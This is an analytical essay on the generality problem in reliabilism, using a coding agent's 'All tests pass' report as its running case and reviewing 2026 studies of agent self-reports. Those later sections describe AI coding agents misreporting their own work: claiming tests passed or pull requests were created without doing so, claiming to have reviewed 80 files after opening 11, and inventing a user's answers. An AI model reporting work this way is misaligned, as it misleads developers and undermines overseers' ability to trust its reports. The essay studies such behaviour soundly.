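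An overseer who gives up reliabilism and asks for reasons instead still faces this difficulty. *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (Bishop 2009) describes someone who knows that a certain expert is highly reliable about American history, decides to defer to her on it, and so believes her when she says that Lincoln was the sixteenth president. The belief is plainly justified, partly by the expert's record. But the person was also deferring to whoever happened to be standing nearest, which is an unreliable way to learn history. To use the expert's record as a reason, the person needs some ground for thinking that this record is the relevant one, and the developer who cites 961 true reports in 1,000 needs the same kind of ground for relying on that figure.

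### Choosing the class afterwards

Feldman warned that people can first decide whether a belief is justified and then describe the process that produced it so that the theory agrees with them. In Bishop's example, a woman called Paula spends from noon until 4:55 balancing her chequebook, which takes a few thousand simple sums. In the next five minutes she forms some absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. Nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true, so she claims the optimistic ones came from a highly reliable process.

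The developer could defend tonight's report in the same way, by counting it among "reports that came with a test run or arrived tonight". At least 891 of the 901 reports in this class are true, so the class is about 99% reliable even if tonight's report is false.

A reasonable-looking class can have the same effect as an obviously contrived one. The team had no special reason to set the cutoff between small and large changes at 50 lines of code. Suppose that 15 of the 60 large changes affected between 51 and 100 lines, and that 12 of the reports on those 15 were true. If the team moves the cutoff to 100, there are 55 small changes with 50 true reports, a rate of 91%. Tonight's 60-line change then counts as small, so the reliability of the developer's belief rises from 53% to 91%, which passes the 90% standard.

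The number of classes a report belongs to doubles with each feature recorded. If the team records ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a report arrived at night or mentioned a particular file, tonight's report belongs to 1,024 classes (2¹⁰), because each feature can be either matched or ignored. Many of these classes will contain only a few past reports, and small classes can have perfect records by chance. If each report in a class of five independently has a 70% chance of being true, all five will be true about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A company selling the agent could search for a class where all five reports were true, and a competitor could search the same records for a class where only two of five were.

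Reynolds proposes fixing the description of the process before seeing how it performs on new tasks. Otherwise, a system that looks things up in medical guidelines may get a reputation for answering medical questions reliably, and people will then trust it on questions that require a new measurement of the patient. Buijsman likewise holds that we must choose the range of cases independently of whether the process is reliable over it. This would stop the seller and the competitor from searching for a class that suits them, but it would not settle whether the line belongs at 50 or 100, because the team could have chosen either in advance and in good faith.

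### Unknown rates and undetermined classes

Some of the developer's uncertainty comes from lacking information they could get. The 95% rate for small untested changes is based on only 40 reports, so by a standard calculation the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. More reports would narrow that range. The developer also doesn't know that the agent ran no tests before tonight's report, but could find out by opening the log.

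But suppose the team had ten million reports, knew every rate in the table almost exactly, and had read tonight's log. It would know that the report belongs to three classes, with rates of 96.1%, 70%, and 53%. Counting more reports would not show which of these rates is the reliability of the process that produced the developer's belief.

A reliabilist could reply that one type is relevant even if nobody can identify it in practice. Feldman would allow this, since, as Olsson notes, he did not require a solution to supply a usable method for finding the type. But something would still have to make that type the relevant one, and Conee and Feldman consider the prospects of finding such a thing "worse than bleak".

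Hájek, too, separates the metaphysical problem of whether there is a single correct probability from the epistemological problem of what we should believe. He thinks the metaphysical problem disappears once we accept that all probabilities are conditional. The probability that tonight's tests pass then always depends on a condition, such as that the agent wrote a report, or that it wrote one without running the tests, and the probabilities given different conditions can all be correct together. The epistemological problem remains, because the developer has to accept or reject the change tonight and can't act on all of these probabilities at once.

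Reliabilists would give up more by taking this option. They would be saying that the developer's belief is justified relative to all reports and unjustified relative to untested ones, whereas we ordinarily call a belief justified without relativising it to a class. We say that Smith's belief about the maple is justified, for example, without adding "as a case of vision". Reliabilism was supposed to explain why such beliefs are justified, and to do that it needs a rule that picks one class. Its defenders have looked for one in everyday language, psychology and statistics.

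## Can any rule pick out the right reference class?

The developer's belief in tonight's report is 96.1%, 70% or 53% reliable, depending on whether we count all past reports, only the untested ones, or only those on large untested changes. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing among figures like these.

### What people would call the process

Mark Heller's 1995 rule leaves the choice to whoever is evaluating the belief. According to Olsson's *Reliabilism* (2016), Heller holds that the meaning of "reliable" depends heavily on the evaluator's context, which picks out a single type of process. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to keep paying for the agent. All 1,000 past reports bear on that decision, so the manager can correctly call the developer's belief reliably formed. A colleague who has been complaining about untested changes has the 100 untested reports in mind, and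 can correctly call the same belief unreliably formed. They don't contradict each other, because each means something different by "reliable".

Conee and Feldman reply that context seldom settles which class is meant. They describe a man with three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. He lists them, jump-starts the car, and calls the process he used reliable. We know which process he means because he has just listed the options. People rarely do that before they judge a belief, so when someone asks whether the developer was right to believe the report, the context may not supply a class. Heller's rule also gives little help to a developer working alone with no evaluator to consult.

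Olsson thinks people agree about types far more than this, even when nobody has named one. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people prefer names of middling generality, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in one of her studies at least 530 of 540 answers used the middle-level word. Rosch attributed this to our wanting categories to be few but informative. From "chair" we learn that we can sit on the thing, while from "furniture" we learn almost nothing, and "kitchen chair" adds little. Olsson expects people to describe ways of forming beliefs at the same middle level, saying "she saw it" rather than "she perceived it" or "she saw it clearly".

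Martin Jönsson tested this in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). He showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had come to believe them. In two experiments people converged on the same verbs, and for some clips everyone agreed. In a third, judgments of these processes' reliability correlated very strongly with judgments of whether the characters' beliefs were justified and amounted to knowledge. This is good evidence that people connect justification with reliability, as reliabilists say they do, though it doesn't show that people estimate reliability correctly. The clips also showed everyday scenes rather than puzzle cases like Gettier's.

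Most people, if asked how the developer came to believe that the tests pass, would probably answer "the agent said so". That answer puts tonight's belief in the same reference class as all the other reports, where the figure is 96.1%.

Goldman raised a difficulty for this approach in correspondence with Olsson. John sees Susan across a room, and seeing is reliable. But something partly blocks his view, and partly blocked seeing is unreliable. Yet it blocks only her body, and he can see her face, which makes the process reliable again. Olsson's answer is to start with the most specific category anyone has raised, note whether it is reliable, and then choose the broadest category that matches it in reliability. John's process therefore counts simply as seeing.

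Suppose that 90% is reliable enough, and that someone has raised both the missing test run and the size of the change. The most specific category for tonight's report is then "large and untested", which is unreliable, so the rule picks the broadest category that is also unreliable, "untested". If the change had been 30 lines long, the most specific category would have been "small and untested", which is 95% reliable, and the rule would have gone back to "the agent said so". In both cases the most specific category determines the verdict, and the broader one only gives it a shorter name. So the developer's belief is justified until a colleague mentions the missing test run. Olsson expects such conversations to end quickly in practice, but his rule doesn't specify which categories people should have raised. He describes it as an account of how people classify processes, not as a method for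 finding the correct type when they disagree.

### Evidence, mental processing and the log

Juan Comesaña (2006) proposed a rule that doesn't depend on what anyone says. As Buijsman quotes it, a belief is justified if the person bases it on evidence they have, and forming that belief on that evidence is a reliable type of process. The developer's evidence is the agent's report, so the type is believing that all tests pass because the report says so, which again gives 96.1%.

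This rule works only if we can say how much of what the developer read belongs to the evidence. The message also described a specific mistake in one function, and perhaps no other report has contained those words. If the evidence is the whole message, the type has one member, and the single case problem returns. Arithmetic causes a different problem. Suppose someone believes that 17 × 19 is 323 because a horoscope gave 323 as a lucky number. The product is always 323, so nobody who believes this on that evidence can be wrong, and the rule counts the belief as perfectly reliable.

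Comesaña's defence is that every theory of justification has to explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, including evidentialism, Conee and Feldman's own view, which holds that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. Reliabilists may then use the same explanation as evidentialists. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* rejects this defence, arguing that Comesaña's rule leaves the problem unsolved and produces new bad verdicts, and that evidentialism faces no similar problem.

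In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons instead looks at the steps of the believer's thinking. He defines an algorithm as a detailed procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and a parameter as a psychological variable that systematically affects how the procedure runs. Two episodes of thinking belong to the same type if they follow the same algorithm with the same parameter values. In vision, for example, lighting is a parameter because it affects how quickly and accurately we process what we see. Lyons accepts that these types are very different from the ones people ordinarily talk about.

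His rule handles the person who adds two numbers when asked to multiply them well. Adding 2 and 2 happens to give the right answer, but the person follows the same procedure as when they add 3 and 5, because the numbers are only its inputs. The belief that 2 × 2 is 4 therefore belongs in the same class as all the person's wrong answers, so it is unjustified.

Lyons's types can be very specific about the developer but broad about the agent. How closely the developer was reading may be a parameter, but the missing test run isn't one, because it made no difference to the developer's thinking. Someone who follows Goldberg could try to narrow the type by including the agent's processing as well as the developer's. Buijsman thinks this would change nothing, since an AI system takes the same steps for every input. That is plausible for a program that labels photographs, but less clearly true of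 an agent. The underlying model does the same kind of calculation in every job, but the agent runs the tests in some jobs and not in others. Whether that makes one algorithm or two depends on whether we describe the calculations or the actions. Lyons designed his rule for human thinking, where this choice doesn't come up in the same form.

When a developer reads only the report, Comesaña, Olsson and Lyons all group the developer's belief tonight with beliefs in reports that came from real test runs, because nothing in the developer's evidence or thinking distinguished the two kinds of case.

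Opening the log can change this. The developer then has more evidence, people would say that the developer "checked the log", and comparing the report with the log takes different steps from accepting the report. If the log contains a full run after the last edit, the belief belongs to a class in which 99% of beliefs are true. If it contains no run and the developer believes the report anyway, the belief belongs to a class in which 70% are true. But the log has to affect the belief. A developer who opens it, scrolls to the bottom and believes the report for the same reason as before has formed the belief in the same way as someone who never looked.

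A developer who finds no test run and still believes the report therefore has an unjustified belief, while a colleague who never opened the log has a justified one. Some reliabilists welcome the conclusion about the developer because it explains defeaters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a friend tells Alice that the vase she sees as red is actually white under a red light. If she still believes it is red, her process is now vision while ignoring a warning, rather than vision alone. The conclusion about the colleague is harder to accept when the colleague's job is to judge the agent's work, and none of the three rules determines whether the colleague should have looked.

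### Dividing the class until the rate stops changing

James Beebe's rule (2004) can take account of the missing test run whether or not the developer knows about it. The rule has two steps, as Dutant and Olsson (2013) explain in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* The first step keeps only types whose members solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. This rules out very broad types such as "reading", but it leaves far too many, because any type that passes will still pass with "on a Wednesday" added to it.

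The second step uses frequencies. A feature F is statistically relevant to a type T if it changes the share of true beliefs:

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

A type is homogeneous if no feature divides it into parts with different shares of true beliefs. Beebe's rule picks the broadest homogeneous type that includes the episode in question.

For tonight's belief, we start with all 1,000 reports. Reliability is 99% when the agent ran the tests and 70% when it didn't, so we divide the reports there and keep the untested ones. Among those, reliability is 95% for small changes and 53% for large ones, so we divide again and keep the large ones. If neither the day of the week nor anything else makes a further difference, we stop. The belief then has a reliability of 53%, which seems right for a report on a large untested change, and the rule has excluded the day of the week without anyone having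 to judge whether it is relevant.

Dutant and Olsson prove that we can't stop dividing there. Of the 60 reports on large untested changes, 32 were true. Being true is a feature that only some of these reports have, so we can divide by it too, which gives one group that is 100% true and another that is 0% true. We can divide any type that contains both true and false beliefs in the same way. So either Beebe's rule selects no type, or it selects one whose reliability is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false. In the second case every true belief is reliably formed, including the true belief of someone who decides that her door is locked because she can't bear the alternative.

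Buijsman shows that the same thing happens in the adding example, with features that look less contrived. Each narrower range of numbers gives a different success rate, so under Beebe's rule we have to keep narrowing until only 2 × 2 is left. The belief that 2 × 2 is 4 then counts as perfectly reliable, even though the person can't multiply.

Ignoring small differences doesn't prevent the collapse. Suppose a feature counts only if it moves the rate by at least 20 percentage points. In any class that contains both true and false beliefs, at least one of two selections, only the true beliefs or only the false ones, moves the rate by at least 50 points.

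A more promising repair comes from Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe adapted. Salmon allowed only divisions that we can make without reference to the outcome. If we draw coloured balls from an urn, we may divide the draws by which hand we used, but not by whether the ball was red. This rule excludes the class of true reports. Dutant and Olsson object with the example of a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is right much more often when there are maples nearby, so being near maples is a relevant feature, and it doesn't obviously refer to whether he is right. But being near them gives him no better grounds for his belief.

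Similarly, in the invoice case, the agent made an edit that a careful programmer would have made. Nearly all untested reports on such edits are true, but this doesn't help a developer who can't tell which edits are of that kind. Dutant and Olsson conclude that the repaired rule measures how likely one particular belief was to be true in its circumstances. A badly formed belief can be very likely to be true in lucky circumstances.

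They also construct a case where two overlapping classes are both homogeneous and neither lies inside a broader homogeneous one, so the rule doesn't select a unique type. This seems less serious than the collapse. If no division changes the rate within either class, their overlap must have the same rate as each class, so both give the belief the same reliability.

Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, tries to save the rule by restricting the divisions further. A division counts only if it gives a narrower problem, a narrower procedure or a narrower kind of thinker. Suppose a type contains three true beliefs and two false ones, all formed by solving the same problem in the same way. The restriction then rules out separating the true from the false, so the type keeps its reliability of 60%. But it also seems to exclude outside conditions such as good light, which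 reliabilists want to count. Kampa replies that such conditions affect the inputs, and that problems with different inputs are different problems.

*Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (Tolly 2019) presents a dilemma for Kampa's proposal. On one reading the types are far too narrow, and on the other the proposal doesn't make clear what reliabilism implies. The invoice case forces a similar choice. If the input is the sentence "All tests pass", all 1,000 reports present the same problem, and the missing test run makes no difference. If the input is the exact message, tonight's belief may be the only one of its type.

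### Counting only similar cases

Buijsman accepts a broad type but doesn't count everything that belongs to it. He imagines a person using a computer that names the objects in photographs she can't see. The computer was right more than 90% of the time in tests, and when it reports a dog, she believes the picture contains a dog.

But a program like this is unreliable when judged over all possible inputs. Many possible arrangements of pixels are nonsense, such as static, and most such programs cannot answer "I don't know". They also fail on realistic pictures. Buijsman cites a 2019 study in which Alcorn and colleagues rotated familiar vehicles into different poses. The software recognised the vehicles in their usual positions but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and it classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

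Even so, Buijsman thinks such programs can clearly give us justified beliefs about the kinds of pictures they handle well. A reliabilist who agrees has to either find a narrower type of process or count fewer cases within the broad type. The rules of Comesaña, Olsson and Lyons don't give a narrower type, because nothing in the user's evidence or thinking separates an upright bus from an overturned one. Beebe's rule does give one, but the rule fails. Buijsman therefore concludes that we should count fewer cases for every way of forming beliefs, not only for those that rely on AI.

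He restricts the cases partly by what the belief is about. Image software is good at recognising teapots and hammers but bad at screens and printers. If the software reports a hammer, we should count the other cases in which it reports a hammer and those in which it misses one.

The remaining restriction is that the input must be similar to the actual one. For a photograph of a white man's face, we count mainly similar faces, and only plausible ones, so we leave out faces with three eyes. Buijsman mentions a measure from research on machine learning that makes "similar" precise:

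distance between two inputs = the sum, over all their features, of (the difference in that feature ÷ how much that feature typically varies)

Dividing by the typical variation stops a feature with large numbers, such as income, from outweighing one with small numbers, such as age. The adding method does badly under this approach, as it should, because the cases closest to 2 × 2 include 2 × 3 and 3 × 3, where adding gives the wrong answer.

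David Henderson and Terence Horgan argued against counting only nearby cases, using a variation on the fake-barn story. In their district every yellow building is a real barn, but there are many fake barn fronts in other colours. Athena has long experience of recognising barns, but she mistakes many of the fronts for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. Fortuna's method is very reliable in this district and Athena's isn't, yet only Athena's beliefs seem justified. Henderson and Horgan concluded that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds to produce justified beliefs.

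A software team could have someone like Fortuna too. Suppose a new employee has seen one accurate report with a green tick beside it and now believes any report with a green tick. The employee doesn't know that, in this team, the software around the agent adds the tick only after a full test run. Nearly all of the beliefs the employee forms this way will be true, but the employee won't know why.

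Peter Graham responds, as Buijsman reports, that reliability across many worlds is too much to ask. Some birds recognise mates by beak colour, which works where they live but would fail in many other places. Graham requires only that a process be reliable in normal conditions, meaning those in which natural selection or learning gave it the function of producing true beliefs. Athena's method meets this requirement, but Fortuna's does not, because it is reliable by luck.

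Normal conditions are hard to define for an AI system. We could define them as conditions like those in its training data, but Buijsman points out that training data often leaves out normal cases, such as a stop sign with some tape on it. We could instead use the conditions its designers intended, but designers can expect too much or too little of a system. The makers of GPT-3, an early large language model, were surprised by how many tasks it could do, but their surprise doesn't make it unjustified to rely on GPT-3 for those tasks. Our everyday idea of what is normal isn't enough either. Most faces are normal in that sense, but some face software was highly accurate only for white men.

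Buijsman keeps Graham's idea that the reliability must not be accidental, which is meant to exclude Fortuna, but leaves a full account of it to future work. His verdict on Athena depends on the size of the district. Her belief is justified if the district is small, because the similar cases then include many real barns elsewhere. If the district is very large, her belief is unjustified, though she may not be to blame for it. He admits that the range must be reasonably large but not too large.

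In the developer's case, the team's 1,000 reports all ended "All tests pass". Buijsman's restriction by content would require us to also count jobs in which every test passed but the agent reported a failure.

Similarity is harder to apply, first because we have to decide what counts as the input. For a photograph program, it is the photograph. For an agent, it is presumably the request and the code the agent started with. Running the tests is something the agent does after receiving that input, so the comparison class would include similar jobs whether or not the agent ran the tests, and tonight's missing test run would not count against the belief. We could avoid this by treating everything that happened before the agent wrote its report as the input to the report, but nothing in Buijsman's account requires this.

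We would also have to choose which features to compare. Suppose we use the number of lines changed, which typically varies by 20, and the length of the job. Tonight's job changed 60 lines and took forty minutes. Another forty-minute job that renamed a variable on 60 lines is at distance 0 from it. A forty-minute job that changed 10 lines of date arithmetic in the same invoice function is at distance 2.5 (50 ÷ 20). Most programmers would say the second job is much more like tonight's. The formula fails if we add a yes-or-no feature for whether the agent ran the tests. It divides by each feature's typical variation, which is usually the median distance from the feature's median value. Nine in ten reports followed a test run, so that distance is zero and the formula divides by zero. Someone has to decide by hand how much a missing test run matters, which is what the rule was supposed to determine.

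### The narrowest class with enough cases

No proposed rule is generally accepted, and some philosophers argue that reliabilists don't have to supply one. Bishop, for example, replies that the generality problem is everybody's problem, since anyone who cites a source's record as a reason to believe it must say which record is relevant. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) defends this kind of reply.

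Goldman goes further and argues that the problem isn't confined to theories of belief. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots in basketball. Henry can't describe how she grips the ball or chooses an angle, but he can tell that she has a reliable way of shooting. Goldman infers that we can correctly call a process reliable without being able to describe its type in any detail, and he doubts that a solution has to name a single type for every belief.

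This works for Henry as long as Geraldine keeps taking the kind of shot he has been watching. If she moves to the halfway line, he needs to know whether distance matters before he can apply her record to the next shot. The developer faces the same difficulty tonight, because most of the team's reports followed a test run and this one didn't. If Bishop is right, evidentialists have no advantage over reliabilists here, but the developer still has to decide whether to accept the change.

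Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which we have dependable statistics. Tonight that is probably the class of large untested changes. It contains 60 reports, of which 32 were true, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%, which is still far below 90%. The team might narrow the class further, to large untested changes in the invoice code. But if that class contained only four reports, three of them true, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%, and the developer should go back to the class of 60.

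Reichenbach was telling people how to estimate a probability, while Lyons and Comesaña were explaining what justifies a belief. His advice therefore lets the developer use the size of the change and the missing test run, even though neither helped form the belief. It also gives the developer a reason to open the log and find out which narrower class the report belongs to.

The advice doesn't specify how many cases are needed for dependable statistics. It also doesn't settle which class to use when two are equally well supported and neither contains the other, such as large untested changes and untested changes made at night. If 53% of reports in the first class were true and 92% in the second, the developer would have to find reports that belong to both, and there might be only three. Following the advice also requires knowing which past reports were true, and the team knew that only because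 someone had independently run the tests after every job.

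## Which kinds of agent report have proved accurate?

The invented team reran the tests after every job, but researchers who study real work can seldom do that. They work from recorded sessions, each a continuous stretch of work between a developer and an agent, and compare the agent's messages with the log or with what the developer wrote next.

Three such studies from 2026 draw on *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recordings that Joachim Baumann and colleagues compiled from open-source developers who installed a tool that logs their coding agents' sessions. The collection keeps growing, and by September 2026 it covered more than 700 repositories and 2 million agent actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release of 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that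 developers had exported with another tool and published. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce, covers 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 3,627 from the lab's internal work.

Because of this overlap, agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. The developers in SWE-chat all volunteered and worked on public code, and Claude Code ran 82.9% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. If these developers give unusual instructions, for example, that will affect all three studies.

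### Leaving things out

A report can leave out most of what an agent did and still contain nothing false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much reports leave out:

omission = actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log

Mean omission was 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven.

The omission figure is less alarming than it sounds because it mostly reflects how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the procedure matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions, so omission is at least 0.93 even if every claim is true. A sentence such as "I updated the date handling in all twelve files" would count as covering a single edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports have to be shorter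 than logs.

Their other measure, recoverability, has the same limitation. They gave a language model only the final report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. They then scored the list against the log:

F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions on the list + actions in the log)

A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The mean was 0.202 and the median 0.143. But a list of four correct actions would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.127, against a log of 59 actions, so the typical report did about as well as a short, entirely accurate one would. A developer might also recover more than the model did, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. Developers routinely add such steps. When a report mentions an edit to a file, for example, they assume that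 the agent read the file first.

Which actions a report omits matters more than how many. The omission measure counts a file the agent glanced at and a test run that failed equally. A report that omits forty file reads and one deletion therefore scores the same as one that omits forty-one file reads, though only the deletion is likely to matter to the developer. About 0.3% of the 355,942 actions in the sessions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders.

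An omission can also mislead if the reader would have expected to hear the missing fact. If the agent writes that the invoice fix is done, the developer will assume that no test was failing when it stopped. Transluce therefore counts a summary as misleading if the agent claims success but leaves out an error that appeared during the work.

A report that leaves out more than usual is only a weak sign that the work is bad. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

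### Claims with no action behind them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted claims from final reports. Of these, 62.7% were action claims, 32.0% were outcome claims, and 5.3% were claims of not having done something. They compared 99 of the claims with the logs by hand.

One agent reported "All tests pass" but had never run the tests. Its log showed twelve actions, all of them file reads or text searches through the test files. This is like the invoice case, except that it comes from a real log and nobody knows whether the tests would have passed.

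In another session, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project. The log contained edits and a project status check, but no push. A third agent wrote "Created PR #117" after inspecting an automated check and reading some files, without running any command that would create a pull request.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe these claims as cases where the agent asserts an outcome without having taken the action that would produce it. But "Created PR #117" reports an action, and an overseer can check it by looking for one command. "Posted PR review comment on PR #22", one of the claims that held up, matched a single command in the log.

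Some reports also gave numbers that could not be confirmed from the log, such as "modified 39 files" where the log showed a handful of edits. These numbers may be true, since one command can change many files. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) includes a starker case, told by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in an interview. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to review, and the agent reported that it had reviewed them all when it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but anyone with the log could have refuted the agent's claim about what it did.

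Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to estimate how common unsupported claims are. They used simple matching rules where these worked and a reviewing model for most of the rest, and classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. They draw no conclusion from this figure, because the model's verdicts matched their own on only 56% of the 99 claims they coded by hand. They judged 63 of those 99 claims unsupported, but that isn't an estimate for all claims either, because they chose the 99 to cover each of the model's different verdicts, which gave the sample a different mix from the whole set.

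Transluce looked for overselling, which is closer to an overseer's concern. An agent oversells if a reasonable user who read only its messages would think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports, and if the agent could easily have given an accurate account. A claim can count as overselling if something in the session contradicts it, or if the agent says that something works without having checked. A caveat excuses the claim only if the caveat identifies the specific gap, so "Let me know if you hit issues" would not excuse an agent that had skipped the tests.

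A reviewing model applied these rules to each session and found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions. It rated 1.8% of the sessions as severe, meaning the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, as when untested code went live.

Transluce's examples range from mild to severe. In a mild case, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working". The page was behind a login, so the agent had never seen the menu. The link was probably there, and the user could check by looking. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented specific choices for the user and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

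The 34.7% figure is the share of sessions in which the agent oversold in any message, including one about a side issue or one that it corrected a few minutes later, not the share of final reports that mislead. It mostly describes Claude Opus 4.6, which accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 sessions. Newer models have since overtaken it. Rates for the other models range from 17.4% to 62.2%, but both extremes come from fewer than 50 sessions. Transluce warns against comparing models at all, because developers use them for different tasks.

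In its own 3,627 sessions, Transluce found overselling in 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%. The overselling rate was one-sixth of the SWE-chat rate, even though the same model reviewed both sets of sessions under the same rules. The users and the tasks differed, and the study does not show which difference was responsible. A developer who wants to apply one of these rates to their own agent therefore faces the generality problem in practice.

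### Reports that follow the plan

Many agents write a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a final report, and asked whether the report was closer to the plan or to the log. To compare them, they reduced each to a sequence of action types.

Suppose the agent plans to read the invoice function, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the function, reads it again, and stops. Its report mentions the edit and a test run. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so the divergence between plan and work is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Both steps in the report appear in the plan, but only the edit appears in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the difference between these shares "repair":

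repair = share of the report's steps found in the plan − share of the report's steps found in the log

Here it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative number means it is closer to the log.

Across all 2,327 sessions, median repair was exactly zero, and repair was positive in only 38.7% of sessions. But repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that sorting the sessions by divergence also sorts them by repair. The median report was closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, but reports tended to describe the plan when agents had departed furthest from it. Such departures are common, since the agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

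Part of this correlation could be an artefact, because both measures use the log. A log with an unusual mix of actions will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises divergence and repair together. Adjusting for the length of all three sequences hardly changed the result, so short logs probably don't explain the correlation, but an unusual mix of actions still could.

The measure is also coarse because it sorts all actions into six types. A test run and a text search both count as running a command, so an agent that planned to run the tests but only searched through them would count as following its plan, even if it then reported that all tests passed.

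Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that drift toward the plan doesn't show that reports are wrong about outcomes, or that agents intend to mislead. Developers were no more likely to correct the code after an agent departed from its plan, so departures were not a sign of bad work. An agent often has good reason to drop a step once it has read the code. But if the agent changed course, the parts of its report that repeat the plan are the ones an overseer most needs to check against the log.

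Agents may often depart from their plans on long, difficult projects too. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine-learning paper without human help. Three failed, and one recurring fault was that agents drifted away from the planned implementation when it became difficult. Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate, and the finding concerns the agents' work rather than their reports.

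### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues relied on the developers instead of the log, looking for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about what it had done. A language model extracted nearly 30,000 candidates, and a second pass discarded almost half because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93%.

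In 22.58% of the episodes, part of the problem was that the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. Typically, the agent said a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed, or the agent reported a successful upload or test run and the next message showed otherwise. Agents more often violated an explicit instruction (38.33%) or misunderstood what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could belong to several categories. In more than a quarter of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken an instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

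These are mostly outcome claims that quickly and visibly proved false. The study has no record of problems that developers silently fixed or never noticed. It also misses nearly all reports that were true by luck. If an agent reports "All tests pass" without running the tests, and the developer then runs them and sees them pass, the developer has nothing to complain about. So the study counts reports that turned out to be false, whereas Transluce also counts unsupported reports that may have been true.

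The share of objections that concern inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026. That doesn't mean false reports became more frequent, because developers objected less often overall. For example, if objections fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages, and objections to false reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25% even though false reports became rarer.

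The mix of tools also changed. Some agents work inside a code editor, where the developer follows along, and others run from a command line, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs. Inaccurate reports made up 20.36% of the episodes with editor agents and 26.66% of those with command-line agents. Command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, so the overall share of inaccurate reports would have grown even if the share in each group had stayed the same. The upward trend within each group was not statistically significant, so the evidence that agents' reports are getting worse is weak.

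### Why the percentages don't conflict

Inaccurate reports make up 22.58% of developers' objections, severe overselling occurs in 1.8% of sessions, and 35.3% of individual claims are unsupported. These figures don't contradict each other, because each is a share of something different.

We can partly convert the per-episode rate into a per-session rate. An inaccurate report was involved in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes, or about 3,640. If each of these came from a different session, they would affect 18% of the 20,574 sessions, so the per-session rate is at most 18%. This is about half of Transluce's 34.7% for SWE-chat, as we would expect if developers notice or mention only some of the overselling.

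The figures of 34.7% of sessions and 35.3% of claims are similar mostly by coincidence, because a session with many claims has many chances to contain a bad one. If each session had ten claims and each claim independently had a 4% chance of being oversold, about a third of sessions would contain at least one oversold claim. If 35.3% of claims were unsupported and each report made four, also independently, about 82% of reports would contain at least one unsupported claim.

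Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's figure of 35.3% is far higher than what Transluce found in sessions from the same collection, and the different denominators alone don't explain the gap. Unsupported claims may be concentrated in a minority of sessions. Transluce also excludes claims too trivial to mislead anyone, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count. Their figure also depends on a reviewing model whose verdicts they decline to rely on.

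None of these figures measures reliability in Goldman's sense. To measure how reliable it is to believe "All tests pass", someone would have to collect such reports and run the tests. These studies used recordings of finished sessions, which can show that an agent had no support for a claim, and sometimes that the claim was false, but not how often unsupported claims were true.

### When the work fails

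The reliability of an agent's reports of success depends on how often it fails as well as on how openly it reports failure. Suppose an agent reports success after half of its failures, on easy and hard jobs alike. On easy jobs it fails 4 times in 100, so it produces 96 true reports of success and 2 false ones, and about 2% of its reports of success are false. On hard jobs it fails 60 times in 100, so it produces 40 true reports of success and 30 false ones, and about 43% are false.

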